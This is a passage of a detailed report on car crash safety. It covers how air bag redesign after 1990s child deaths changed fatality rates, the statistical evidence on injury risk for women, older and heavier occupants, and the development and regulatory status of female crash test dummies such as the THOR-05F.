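NHTSA's conclusion about closeness explains how air bags came to strike people, but it doesn't fully explain which of them died. The share of deaths in frontal crashes caused by air bags was about three times as high among drivers aged 70 or over as among those up to 55. Some of the older drivers may have sat closer, but older bodies are also more fragile.

### A weaker test and a gentler bag

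Carmakers could quickly make air bags gentler by using less propellant, which engineers call depowering, but they doubted that depowered bags would pass the 30 mph test with unbelted dummies. In April 1995 a Ford engineer proposed lowering the test speed to 25 mph. In 1996 the American carmakers' association suggested putting the vehicle on a sled instead of crashing it. The sled test would spread the change of speed over 125 milliseconds, making it gentler than a barrier crash in a typical car of the 1990s and similar to one in a large car of the 1970s.

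Between April and August 1996, NHTSA ran 89 tests with original and depowered air bags. Child dummies placed close to the bag had much lower neck readings when it was depowered, and the agency predicted 44% fewer deaths among children aged 1 to 12 who were out of position. Adult dummies seated normally but without belts had slightly higher chest readings with depowered bags, so NHTSA also had to estimate how many adults the change might kill.

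The forecast was for 0.3 to 2.8% more deaths among properly seated adults as a whole. For unbelted passengers, the forecast increase was 1.9 to 15.6%. The 16% given in Kahane's summary as the worst case for unbelted adults is the upper figure, rounded. For unbelted drivers, who are far more numerous, the forecast increase was less than 1%.

NHTSA allowed the sled test from March 19, 1997. Carmakers used it for about 70% of the vehicles they sold in model year 1998 and for 99% by the start of model year 1999. Peak pressure fell by an average of 13% in both drivers' and passengers' bags. Pressure built up 24% more slowly in drivers' bags and 18% more slowly in passengers' bags. Some makers also changed how they folded, tethered or positioned the bag.

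Meanwhile, parents were moving their children to the back seat. In 1996 carmakers, insurers and others pledged almost $10 million to a national education campaign. NHTSA reports that 78% of parents surveyed that year thought a child of eight or under could safely ride in front of an air bag, compared with 18% in 2002. In crash records from Florida, Maryland and Utah, the share of child passengers riding in front fell between 1995 and 2001 from 26% to 8% for ages up to 3, from 33% to 19% for ages 4 to 7, and only from 39% to 35% for ages 8 to 12.

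Kahane separated the effect of the redesigned bags from the effect of the campaigns by comparing old and new vehicles over the same years. Between 1998 and 2003, first-generation bags killed 353 children per billion vehicle-years (a vehicle-year is one vehicle on the road for one year). The rate for redesigned bags was 62, which is 83% lower. Before 1998, the rate for first-generation bags had been 887. Those bags had not changed, so the 60% fall in their rate must have come mostly from changes in behaviour. Together, the redesign and the changes in behaviour reduced the rate by 93%.

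Redesigned bags might kill fewer children in slow crashes but still protect them poorly in fast ones, so Kahane also looked at deaths in all frontal crashes. The risk of death for children in the front seat was 45% lower with redesigned bags than with first-generation ones, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 56%. Part of this drop occurred because the youngest children had moved to the back seat, and older children survive crashes better. Within age groups, the risk fell by 58% for ages 1 to 5 and by 31% for ages 6 to 10, which made both groups about as safe as they would have been with no passenger bag. Children aged 11 and 12 had already benefited from first-generation bags and kept that benefit with the redesigned ones.

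The fall was also larger than the investigators' count of bag-caused deaths could explain. Those deaths were 42% of the total, so removing 83% of them would lower the total by only 35%. Kahane suggested that the early bags had also killed some children in faster crashes that the investigators' definition excluded.

The feared increase in adult deaths did not appear. Drivers' risk of death in frontal crashes was unchanged, with a margin of error from 5% lower to 4% higher. The risk was 5% lower for passengers aged 13 or over, 7% lower for unbelted passengers (the group NHTSA had worried about most), and 5% higher for unbelted drivers. None of these three differences was statistically significant.

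These figures are also averages. Among belted passengers aged 70 or over, in models that carmakers are known to have depowered, the risk was 32% higher with the new bags, right at the threshold of statistical significance. Kahane tested dozens of subgroups, so one or two such results would be likely by chance even if the new bags had harmed nobody. But the result is weak evidence that the change harmed a small group.

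### The rule of 2000

The sled test was a stopgap and still used only a dummy of a mid-sized man. In 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to improve protection for people of different sizes, belted or not, while minimising the danger from air bags. The resulting rule, issued in May 2000, introduced the small female and child dummies.

It also added tests of the situation that had killed people. To show that a passenger bag inflates gently enough, a laboratory places an unbelted child dummy against the instrument panel and fires the bag. A carmaker can instead fit sensors that switch the passenger bag off when a child is in the seat. For the driver's bag, the laboratory places the small female dummy against the steering wheel. The dummy's position matters as much as its size, because tests with a small female dummy in a normal position might not have revealed the danger of the early bags.

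Some of the new sensors couldn't detect a dummy as they would a person, because dummies lack human flexibility and muscle tone. NHTSA therefore let carmakers test those systems with children and women. The carmaker had to make sure the air bag couldn't fire during the test. Each volunteer sat in a parked car while a technician watched a light that showed whether the bag would fire in a crash.

The rule replaced the sled test with a real crash into a barrier, using unbelted dummies of both a mid-sized man and a small woman. Several consumer and safety groups wanted a top speed of 30 mph, as in the original test. Carmakers, an insurance industry safety group and the National Transportation Safety Board wanted 25 mph, and many of them feared that a faster test would bring back more powerful bags. NHTSA wasn't sure that carmakers could improve protection and reduce the danger at the same time.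 It chose 25 mph because it believed that, when in doubt, it should favour the people air bags had most endangered.

Carmakers phased in the new bags from September 2003. By the end of 2008, investigators had confirmed that air bags had killed two drivers and one adult passenger in vehicles of model year 2004 or later. They had confirmed no child deaths from air bags in those vehicles. Most young children were riding in the back by then, so the new bags were not the only reason.

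## Injury statistics for women, older people and heavier people

An investigator could trace an air bag death to its cause by examining a single car, but most crash injuries can't be explained that way. If a woman breaks an ankle in a frontal crash, examining the car won't show whether a man in the same seat would have broken his. Researchers have to compare thousands of crashes, and their results depend on which crashes they include.

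### Why the totals mislead

Most people who die on the road are men, but men also get into more fatal crashes. According to *Women's Issues in Transportation*, a volume of conference papers with figures up to 2008, women were involved in about a third as many fatal crashes per licensed driver as men.

The comparison between men and women changes when it includes only people who were in a crash. *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes*, a NHTSA report (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026), estimated national totals from detailed investigations of a sample of crashes between 2000 and 2022 in which at least one vehicle had to be towed. Among people aged 13 or over, men made up 65% of the deaths but only half of the people with moderate or worse injuries. Since more men than women were in these crashes, the totals imply that 6.8% of the women and 5.9% of the men had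 a moderate or worse injury, while 0.32% of the women and 0.52% of the men died.

Those rates still aren't based on similar crashes. In *BMI and Risk of Serious Upper Body Injury Following Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2010), a study of 10,941 drivers, men's crashes involved larger changes in speed than women's. Men's crashes were also more likely to happen in the dark and to involve alcohol, a rollover or only one vehicle. Women were more likely to wear a seat belt.

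Other differences put women at greater risk. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurance industry group that runs its own crash tests, described several in *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women* (2021). About 70% of the women in its data and about 60% of the men crashed in cars, while less than 5% of the women and more than 20% of the men crashed in pickups. When one vehicle hit the side or rear of another, men were more likely to be driving the striking vehicle, whose driver is usually safer. Overall injury rates are therefore skewed in opposite directions, because men's more violent crashes make women seem less vulnerable than they are and women's lighter vehicles make them seem more so.

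Researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). A broken bone or concussion is typically a 2 (moderate), and a collapsed lung is a 3 (serious). Whiplash usually counts as minor, so the figures below exclude most cases of it.

Most studies report an odds ratio, the odds of an injury for women divided by the odds for men. The odds are the chance that an injury happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between women and men. If 9% of women and 6% of men suffered an injury, the odds ratio would be 1.55, close to the ratio of the two risks, 1.5.

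### The first estimates

In *Vulnerability of Female Drivers Involved in Motor Vehicle Crashes*, Bose, Seguí-Gómez and Crandall (2011) analyzed national crash data from 1998 to 2008. They found that a belted female driver's odds of severe injury were 47% higher than a belted male driver's in a comparable crash, with an uncertainty range of 28 to 70%. They concluded that regulators should focus on safety designs tailored to women, but they didn't test whether any design would close the gap.

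Deaths allow a stricter comparison, because a driver and a front-seat passenger in the same car go through the same crash. Suppose that in cars with a woman driving and a man beside her, 120 drivers die for every 100 passengers, and that in cars with two men, equal numbers of drivers and passengers die. The passengers are men in both sets of cars, so a woman driver's risk is 1.2 times a man's. This method, called double-pair comparison, cancels out the effects of the crash's speed, the car's weight and whatever the car hit.

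*Injury Vulnerability and Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Technologies* (Kahane, 2013) combined this method with a regression that adjusted for age. The data covered 154,467 vehicles in which the driver or front passenger died between 1975 and 2010. Women's risk of death was 17.0% higher than that of men of the same age, plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. But 78% of the vehicles had no air bags, so the estimate mostly reflects older cars.

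The 17% figure is also an average across ages. Among drivers aged 21 to 30, women's risk was 26% higher than men's, and among those aged 65 to 74 it was 1% lower. Kahane's explanation is that young women are more easily injured than young men (fragility), but men become more likely to die of a given injury at an earlier age than women do (frailty).

Kahane estimated that women's risk of moderate or worse nonfatal injuries was 29% higher than men's overall and 80% higher for the legs. Kahane thought these differences came mainly from physiology. A woman's neck, for example, has a weaker spinal column than a man's but supports a head almost as heavy.

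The most debated figure comes from *Automobile Injury Trends in the Contemporary Fleet* (2019). Forman, Poplin and colleagues found that women's odds of serious injury were 73% higher than men's among belted people in the front seats in frontal crashes. Women's odds were about 2.4 times men's for moderate or worse injuries and 3.8 times for ankle injuries. According to the University of Virginia, where they did the work, they adjusted for age, height, body mass index, crash severity and the car's model year. The university's list doesn't include the weight of the car or of the vehicle it hit.

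### Comparing similar crashes

Researchers usually measure a crash's severity by how much the vehicle's speed changed. Two crashes with the same change can differ, for instance if in one of them a tall pickup rides over the stiff front of a small car. In the IIHS study *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males*, Brumbelow and Jermakian (2021) tried to remove such differences.

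The researchers began with belted drivers in frontal crashes between 1998 and 2015. Women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 3.1 times men's, and their odds of a serious one were 1.9 times men's. The researchers then kept only "compatible" crashes in which a front air bag had fired. They counted a crash as compatible if it involved a single vehicle, if it involved two vehicles of similar size or weight, or if a difference in size or weight would have mattered little.

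In compatible crashes, the odds ratio for moderate or worse injury fell to 2.23, with an uncertainty range of 1.42 to 3.51. For serious injuries outside the arms and legs, it was 0.98, or practically no difference, but the range of 0.56 to 1.7 includes a large gap in either direction. Craig and colleagues quote the 0.98 as though it covered all serious injuries, but it excludes arm and leg injuries, which accounted for most of the remaining gap. Women were still more than two and a half times as likely as men to suffer a moderate leg injury. They were also about 70% more likely to suffer a serious one, though that difference could be due to chance.

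Restricting the crashes this way helps show whether a woman's body fares worse in the same crash, but it leaves out real injuries. When a woman's small car collides with a heavy pickup, her injuries may be due more to the pickup than to her sex, and a new dummy would not change that. *Improving safety for women requires more than a female crash test dummy* (Jermakian, 2022) recommends automatic emergency braking and limits on speeding for such crashes.

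The gaps are smaller in newer data. Dalmotas, Chouinard and colleagues (2023) analysed crashes from 2017 to 2021 and found that women's odds of moderate or worse injury were 34% higher than men's, but their odds of serious or worse injury were only 4.5% higher. Arm and leg injuries were again the main problem.

In *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates in similar crashes* (2025), IIHS used police records from 13 states to compare belted SUV drivers in head-on crashes, where neither driver has the advantage of hitting the other vehicle's side or rear. Women's odds of serious or fatal injury were 17% higher than men's, with a range of 8 to 27%. When the other vehicle was also an SUV, women's odds were 11% higher, with a range from 4% lower to 28% higher. IIHS concluded that the difference was clear only for minor injuries, but it based this on the smaller group of SUV-to-SUV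 crashes, where the estimate is too imprecise to show that the gap differed from 17%.

### The narrowing gap in deaths

*Female Crash Fatality Risk Relative to Males for Similar Physical Impacts* (Noh, Atwood and colleagues, 2022) updated Kahane's work for NHTSA with crashes through 2019, for a total of 255,566 vehicles. The table gives its estimates of how much higher women's risk of death is than men's in the same crash, averaged across drivers and front passengers. A pretensioner tightens the belt when a crash begins, and a load limiter lets the belt give slightly to reduce pressure on the chest.

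| Vehicles | Women's extra risk | Margin of error (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model years 1960–2009 | 18.3% | ± 1.2 |
| Model years 2010–2020 | 6.3% | ± 5.4 |
| Model years 2015–2020 | 2.9% | ± 9.8 |
| Belted, no air bags | 21.0% | ± 3.5 |
| Belted, two front air bags | 9.7% | ± 2.1 |
| Belted, two front air bags, pretensioners and load limiters | 5.8% | ± 3.8 |

The fall from the older models to those of 2010 to 2020 is too large to be chance. The 2.9% for the newest models is much less certain, because few of them had yet been in fatal crashes. Women's true risk in these cars could be anywhere from about 7% lower than men's to 13% higher. Not everyone drives a new car, and for crashes between 2015 and 2019, in vehicles of every age, women's extra risk was 9.1%.

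In crashes that hit the side of the car where the person was sitting, however, women's extra risk of death stayed at 20% or more with every combination of seat belts and air bags that Noh and colleagues examined.

Abrams and Bass (2024), in *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, matched people by seat, age, vehicle type, belt use and air bag deployment in crashes from 1975 to 2020. They found that women from their twenties to their forties had about a 20% higher risk of death than men, and suggested that testing with male dummies might be a cause. This figure is higher than Noh's but compatible with it, because it covers the ages at which the gap is widest and includes decades of old cars.

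The narrowing can't be attributed to any one design change, because many arrived within a few years of each other. Carmakers added air bags, better belts and stronger cabins. NHTSA put small female dummies into its frontal and side tests, and IIHS introduced three new crash tests. Belt use was also higher in the newer vehicles. Both front occupants wore belts in 83% of the 2010 to 2020 vehicles, compared with 31% of the older ones. But Noh and colleagues also found the narrowing when they looked only at belted people, so belt use can't fully explain it.

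In Kahane's breakdown by model year, women's extra risk was 20.5% for 1985 to 1989 vehicles, 12.0% for 1995 to 1999 and 7.0% for 2000 to 2004. NHTSA began phasing in its frontal crash tests with small female dummies in September 2003, so most of the fall came before carmakers had to pass them. Female dummies are therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall, though they may have had some effect, because carmakers had known of the rule since 2000 and could test with small dummies on their own.

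There is weaker evidence that the gap has narrowed for injuries that people survive. Craig and colleagues compared the gap in vehicles from before and after model year 2009 for 36 combinations of injury and crash type. The gap was smaller in the newer vehicles for 21 of the combinations, but only one reduction was statistically significant.

### The 150 models of 2026

Craig and colleagues studied more kinds of injury and crash than anyone before them. They defined 25 outcomes: four levels of overall severity, moderate or worse injuries to 11 body regions, and serious or worse injuries to 10. They fitted a statistical model for each outcome in each of six crash categories: frontal, near-side (on the person's own side), far-side, rear, all four of these combined, and rollovers. Each of the 150 models estimated the odds ratio for women after adjusting for up to 22 other factors, including age,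 height, body mass, belt use, vehicle type and change in speed.

Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models, and men in none. In the other 111, the difference could have been due to chance, though women's odds were higher in 81 of them. The table gives the odds ratios for overall severity, with uncertainty ranges in brackets. The rollover column isn't directly comparable with the others because it used different adjustments.

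| Injury | Frontal | Front, side and rear combined | Rollover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or worse | 1.46 (1.18–1.81) | 1.39 (1.18–1.63) | 1.55 (1.06–2.27) |
| Serious or worse | 1.16 (0.94–1.45) | 1.15 (0.97–1.35) | 1.61 (1.14–2.27) |
| Severe or worse | 1.03 (0.68–1.56) | 0.98 (0.69–1.38) | 1.25 (0.91–1.71) |
| Death | 0.82 (0.64–1.05) | 0.89 (0.74–1.06) | 1.05 (0.72–1.53) |

Outside rollovers, the gap between women and men shrank as injuries became more severe. It was widest for the feet and ankles, where women's odds of a moderate or worse injury in frontal crashes were 2.28 times men's. The difference in deaths was not statistically significant in any type of crash.

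With 150 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce seven or eight significant results, split about evenly between the sexes. The actual split of 39 to none is therefore good evidence of a real difference, but the 39 results are not independent. Twelve come from models that pool the front, side and rear crashes already counted separately. A serious ankle injury also counts as a moderate injury and as a lower-limb injury.

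The count is also a poor measure of how many people a difference affects. Fourteen of the 39 results concern rollovers, which involved less than 4% of the people in the data. NHTSA announced that women have a higher risk in 26% of the models, which is correct, but readers could easily mistake this for 26% of crashes or injuries.

Missing data are a bigger problem. The records lacked at least one value the models needed for about 68% of people. Change in speed was missing for 47%, height and body mass for 35%, and injury data for 21%. Craig and colleagues filled each gap with a value copied from another case and repeated the process ten times to measure the uncertainty this added.

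Filling in missing data lowered the odds ratio for moderate or worse injury from 1.85 to 1.39 for front, side and rear crashes combined. For foot and ankle injuries, it fell from 4.22 to 2.17. Copying data from other people may dilute a real difference between women and men, for example if a woman's missing injury record is filled in from a man's. Analysing only complete records can also distort the result if people with complete records differ from the rest. The direction of the difference is therefore much more certain than its size.

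In an earlier version of the study, from 2023, the results for body regions split fairly evenly between women and men. But for each region, that version had mistakenly compared people with moderate injuries only with people who had minor injuries, leaving out everyone who was unhurt there. Correcting this and making some other improvements shifted the results towards higher odds for women.

Craig and colleagues' results for deaths seem to contradict those of Noh and colleagues, who found a 13.5% higher risk for women in crashes between 2000 and 2019. When Craig and colleagues reran their analysis using only vehicles in which the driver or front passenger had died, as Noh had, the odds ratio rose to 1.12, which is close to Noh's result but still not significant. Noh's method has the advantage of comparing pairs of people in the same crash, while Craig's can adjust for differences in body size.

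Craig and colleagues also adjusted for events during the crash, such as ejection from the vehicle. Kahane reported that unbelted women are more likely than unbelted men to be ejected, presumably because smaller bodies fit more easily through a window. Adjusting for ejection removes this added risk from the comparison, so the models may understate women's total disadvantage.

### Age and body weight

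Age affects survival far more than sex does. Kahane estimated that the risk of death in the same crash rises by 3.11% with each year of age. At that rate, women's average extra risk of 17% equals being about five years older. A 75-year-old male driver was five times as likely to die as a 21-year-old male driver. The ratio was 3.9 for female drivers and 6.7 for male front passengers. The risk may rise more steeply for passengers because people in poor health tend to stop driving but still ride with others.

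Older people are especially vulnerable to chest injuries. In Craig's models for front, side and rear crashes combined, the odds of a moderate or worse chest injury were ten times as high for people aged 65 or over as for people aged 13 to 24, and the odds of death were nearly eight times as high. All 25 outcomes were significantly more likely in the oldest group. These differences are much larger than any between women and men in the same models.

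The age gap also has not clearly narrowed. Kahane estimated that each year of age added 2.9% to the risk in vehicles of the early 1960s, 3.3% in those of the early 1990s and 3.2% in those of 2005 to 2011. Cars became much safer over that time, at about the same rate for older and young people.

Heavier people also face higher risks, mainly in frontal crashes. Body mass index (BMI) is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and a BMI of 30 or more counts as obese. Compared with people whose BMI was 18.5 to 25, obese people had 30% higher odds of a moderate or worse injury in a frontal crash and 86% higher odds of death. Their odds were significantly higher for 16 of the 25 outcomes studied. People with a BMI of 25 to 30 differed little from the comparison group.

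The same models showed no significant difference in deaths between women and men, but a large one between obese people and people of normal weight. The difference by weight could come partly from the car, such as how the belt lies, and partly from illnesses that make an injury harder to survive. Craig and colleagues did not try to separate these causes, and body mass was among the data most often missing.

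NHTSA's announcement of the report mentioned women in the headline, but age and body mass only in a list of additional findings, although the agency's crash tests have no dummy that represents older or heavier people.

### How much to blame on the dummy

*Occupant Sex Equity and Vehicle Safety* (Prasad and Dalmotas, 2026) traces the current dispute to the 73% figure of 2019 and a later *Consumer Reports* article. The article attributed women's injuries to four decades of design around a mid-sized male dummy. On this view, engineers improve what the tests measure, so people whose body types are missing from the tests get less protection. Critics also object that the small female dummy is mostly a scaled-down male dummy. The history of air bags supports the general point that designing to a test can harm people the test leaves out.

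*Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers' Injury Severity* (Fu and Lee, 2022) provides some evidence that ratings describe men's protection better than women's. In two-vehicle crashes in Maryland between 2015 and 2020, women were more likely than men to suffer serious injuries in vehicles with the same number of stars, a difference the rating doesn't show. The crash-test dummy could be the cause, but so could any differences in vehicle weight or driver fragility that the study's adjustments missed.

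The sceptics' best evidence is that cars which did well in tests with male dummies have protected women at least as well as men. Brumbelow and Jermakian found that in compatible frontal crashes, a good rating in IIHS's main frontal test reduced most injuries more for women than for men, and reduced leg injuries by a similar amount for both. IIHS was assessing its own tests, so it had an interest in the answer, but NHTSA's figures on deaths support the same conclusion.

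The mid-sized male dummy already gives IIHS some information about the lower leg, and Jermakian also doubts that a small female version would add to it. Researchers first need to learn how leg injuries happen and how to interpret the sensors in newer dummies.

Comparing types of crash doesn't settle whether male dummies are the main cause of the gap. If they were, one might expect a smaller gap in side crashes, where IIHS has used small female dummies since 2003. The gap in injuries is smaller there. Craig's odds ratio for moderate or worse injury was 1.05 in near-side crashes and 1.46 in frontal ones. But for deaths in cars, Noh and colleagues found that near-side crashes had one of the largest gaps. Women also fared worse in rollovers, and no official American test uses a dummy of either sex to measure injury risk in a rollover.

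NHTSA presented the 2026 report as affirming the need for its new female dummy. The report supports more research on women's injuries, especially to the feet and ankles, but it can't support a particular dummy because it compared people in crashes and didn't test dummies. The new dummy also represents a small woman, and the report found no consistent link between height and injury.

Crash records can show who gets hurt, in what kind of crash and in which part of the body, but not how much of the injury gap between women and men is due to the choice of dummy. This is because every car of a given year had to pass the same official tests with the same few dummies, and nobody has built a comparison group of cars around an average woman. Even in such cars, women might suffer more injuries than men if their bones break under smaller loads. Engineers have to run the same crash with different bodies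 in the seat to separate the effect of the car from the effect of the body.

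## Crash tests with other bodies

Studies of moderate or worse injuries mostly leave out whiplash, an injury to the soft tissue of the neck. But whiplash is the most common and costly disabling injury for people in cars, according to *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests with car seats* (Linder, Kullgren and Svensson, 2026). Most car models protect men from whiplash better than they protect women, though some do the reverse.

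Linder and colleagues chose two car seats, from the Saab 9-3 and the Audi A4, whose protection against neck injury had differed significantly between women and men in records of real crashes. They tested each seat with an average-sized female dummy and an average-sized male dummy in a simulated rear impact at 16 km/h. The two dummies moved in noticeably different ways, and the researchers concluded that results from one can't substitute for results from the other. They describe the study as the first to test average models of both sexes and link the results to injuries in real crashes.

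A separate set of tests suggests what went wrong in the Saab. In *Rear Impact Responses of 50th Percentile Female and Male Dummies*, Carlsson, Kullgren and Svensson (2026) report six sled tests with seats from model years 1998 to 2002. When a crash presses a person's back into one of these seats, the head restraint moves forward to meet the head. In real crashes, this restraint had reduced men's risk of whiplash more than women's.

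When another car hits from behind, the seat pushes the chest forward before the head starts to move, so the head lags behind. The standard measure of this lag is the neck injury criterion:

NIC = 0.2 × a + v²

where a and v are the acceleration and speed of the top of the chest relative to the head, in metres and seconds. The recommended limit is 15. Both dummies scored well below it, because the restraint reached their heads early. A related measure covers the opposite movement, in which the head moves forward ahead of the chest, and on this the female dummy's reading was almost twice the male's. Carlsson and colleagues think the restraint may push an average woman's head forward.

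The seat did well on the standard measure with either dummy, so adding a female dummy to the test would have revealed the problem only if the testers had also measured something new.

### How far two seats can go

Testing two seats is enough to refute the assumption that a seat which protects an average man also protects an average woman, because a single exception disproves it. Linder, Holmqvist and Svensson had already cast doubt on the assumption with computer simulations, in which an average female model had a higher neck injury criterion (NIC) value than a male one at all three severities of the European whiplash test.

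Two seats are too few to show that testing with both dummies would reliably identify seats that protect women poorly. Someone guessing which sex each seat favoured would get both right a quarter of the time. The researchers also chose these seats because they knew that protection differed between the sexes. A stronger study would include seats that protect both sexes equally well, and would have the testers make their predictions before seeing the injury records.

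Researchers also need to know which dummy readings correspond to an injury. In the project *Virtual Testing for Enhanced Rear Impact Safety*, researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden plan to work this out for average women and men by reconstructing real crashes on a computer. In *Improvement and Evaluation of the 50th Percentile Female Prototype Rear Impact Dummy*, Carlsson, Davidsson and Svensson (2026) compared an upgraded female dummy prototype with women who had volunteered for gentle rear impacts. They judged it realistic enough to show how the sexes differ, but said it could still be improved.

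### The THOR-05F

The American programme has concentrated on frontal crashes and smaller women. Its new dummy, the THOR-05F, represents a 5th percentile female, like the small Hybrid III that it may replace. NHTSA used data from women where it could get them, instead of scaling down a man's responses. The dummy has more than 150 sensors and takes three times as many injury measurements as current dummies, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design* (2025). Its measurements include loads on the abdomen and lower legs.

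NHTSA scores a dummy by how much its responses differ from those of cadavers in the same impacts. Lower scores are better, and the agency aims for a score below 2. The scores below come from Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues (2026), in *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update*.

| Body region | Small female Hybrid III | THOR-05F |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Neck | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Shoulder | 2.14 | 0.71 |
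| Chest | 4.25 | 1.50 |
| Abdomen | 3.36 | 1.69 |
| Legs | 2.35 | 1.22 |
| Average | 2.66 | 1.21 |

The new dummy is better in every region, and most of all in the chest, where the old one was least like a person.

The target for the THOR-05F's upper chest comes from six small female cadavers, but the target for its lower chest is still scaled from data on mid-sized men, published in 1997. A good score for the lower chest therefore doesn't show that the dummy's lower chest responds as a small woman's would.

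### Why it took so long

NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018. The agency spent the next four years evaluating them, two more redesigning the chest, and about another year repeating the evaluation. Work on advanced dummies in general began earlier. NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026) recounts that in 2021 a House of Representatives committee complained that this work had lasted almost 15 years.

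The chest caused the most trouble. It has to compress like a human chest but survive repeated crashes, and improving one often worsens the other. The 2018 design did well in the front seats of six cars, three crashed at 30 km/h and three at 56 km/h. Then NHTSA tested it in a back seat on a sled at 56 km/h, with a simple belt that neither tightened at the start of the crash nor gave way under load. The ribs bent permanently, sensors broke and the laboratory lost data. The redesigned dummy went through the same test without significant damage, but its chest score rose from 1.4 to 1.5, which is slightly worse.

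NHTSA also had to check that different copies of the dummy gave similar results. Technicians ran 570 tests in six series, one for each of three dummies at the agency's own laboratory and one at each of three outside laboratories. Each series included 19 kinds of impact, repeated five times. For each measurement, the agency divided the standard deviation by the average and required the result to be no more than 10%. The highest was 9.5%, for blows to the face.

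Data from women's bodies have also been slow to come. NHTSA is still testing female cadavers to learn what loads injure the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis, shins and ankles. Until it has those results, it can't fully convert the dummy's readings into injury risks, and the extra sensors are of limited use for setting pass marks. The samples are small. *Comparison of Female and Male Post Mortem Human Subject Kinematic Responses* (2026), a study of rear-facing seats in severe frontal crashes, tested the bodies of twelve small women.

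A companion dummy for side crashes, the WorldSID-05F, is further behind. In early tests its chest wasn't lifelike enough and its pelvic bones didn't stay in place inside the artificial flesh. The first set of redesigned parts broke, and NHTSA reported in 2026 that a second set, with ribs made of a different material, was in production.

### Where adoption stands

The Department of Transportation released the THOR-05F's design on November 20, 2025, so that manufacturers could build the dummy and carmakers could start testing with it. The release did not require carmakers to use the dummy, although NBC News headlined its story *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies*. The department said only that it would consider the THOR-05F for the star ratings and the safety standards once it had published a final rule. NHTSA still has to finish the injury limits and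 seating instructions, and it plans to run more vehicle crash tests with the updated dummy.

NBC reported that the dummy was not expected in tests of new cars until 2027 or 2028, which now looks optimistic. NHTSA's *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations*, from 2024, placed the THOR-05F among its long-term changes, on a chart running to 2033. For the nearer term, it listed the simpler change of putting the existing small female Hybrid III in the driver's seat in the frontal rating test. In August 2026 NHTSA proposed to delay its updated crashworthiness ratings by two years, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary of the notice.

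Adding a crash test dummy to the regulations can take years. NHTSA proposed adding the mid-sized male THOR in 2023 and hasn't finished. On December 4, 2026, Targeted News Service reported that Humanetics had asked for more time to comment on a specification for the dummy's face.

Congress could force the agency to move faster. A Senate bill, the She DRIVES Act, would require a 5th-percentile female dummy in the front-seat tests that already use male dummies, and would give the department 15 days from enactment to begin changing its rules. The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since July 2025, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 161*, showed no further action in June 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would cost the government about $3.5 million a year for five years, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The Health Divide* (2026).

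### Which body to add

Astrid Linder, a professor at Sweden's national institute for road and transport research, thinks the American programme's choice of female dummy does not represent the average woman. "The average female is still ignored," Linder told the Center for Health Journalism. In 2022, Linder and colleagues released a dummy of an average woman for rear-impact tests. Volvo uses this dummy, which has narrower shoulders and wider hips than the male version.

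That dummy is 160 cm tall and weighs 62 kg, considerably less than the average American woman weighs. Average bodies differ by country and period, so testers would have to decide whose average to use.

The case for using a small female dummy depends on interpolation, the assumption that a car which protects a small woman and a mid-sized man also protects people of sizes in between. If that is true, a second female dummy would add cost but little information. The whiplash studies compared an average woman with an average man and did not include a small woman, so they are evidence against testing with the average man alone, but weaker evidence against interpolation. Interpolation could still fail where a safety device has moving parts that respond to a person's weight and shape, as the Saab's head restraint does.

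NHTSA has not ruled out an average female dummy. It says it needs more frontal sled tests with cadavers of average-sized women, partly to find out whether such a dummy is necessary. It also plans to look for the belt and air bag designs that work best for small women and for average-sized women. If the same designs suit both groups, the small dummy may be enough for frontal crashes. If they don't, Linder's case becomes much stronger.

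Jessica Jermakian, who leads vehicle research at IIHS, doubts that any single dummy will change much. In 2022 Jermakian called a dummy "a crude representation of the complexity of the human body" and argued that putting a female one in the driver's seat might be mostly symbolic. The average American woman now weighs about as much as the mid-sized male Hybrid III, so Jermakian considers that dummy the best available check that belts and air bags can restrain a typical person of either sex. Testers have also spent decades comparing its readings with injuries in real crashes, and a new dummy would lack that record.

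Jermakian wrote three years before the THOR-05F's release, mainly about a smaller Hybrid III. The new dummy's sensors might reveal more about the foot and ankle injuries that women suffer most often, but NHTSA hasn't yet established what its ankle readings mean, so that part of the objection still holds. IIHS itself finds small female dummies useful for some purposes, and in 2022 it added one to the back seat in a frontal test, where it can also represent a child approaching the teens.

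Vogel proposes requiring the THOR-05F in the star ratings now while research on a dummy of an average woman continues. This seems the most practical course because the small dummy already exists, while a frontal dummy of an average woman begun today would not be ready before the mid-2030s if it took as long to develop as the THOR-05F. The risk is that regulators would treat the matter as settled once they had a female dummy of any size.

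### Bodies made of software

With a human body model, engineers could avoid having to choose a single body to test. The model is a computer simulation that divides the skeleton and soft tissue into many small pieces, gives each piece the stiffness and strength of the real material, and calculates the forces on it throughout a crash. An engineer can make the bones thinner, lengthen the legs or recline the seat, then run the crash again without wrecking a car. Jermakian favours such virtual tests for this reason, as a complement to physical ones.

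NHTSA uses these models for research. One study modeled mid-sized women with different bodies to see how much individual differences affected their risk in a frontal crash. Another looked at ankle injuries in women and men, varying the speed and direction of the crash, the distance from the knee to the dashboard and the stiffness of the brake pedal. Researchers have also used CT scans to map how rib cages and pelvises vary among average-sized people, and built that variation into the models. Doing the same with physical dummies would require a new dummy for every shape.

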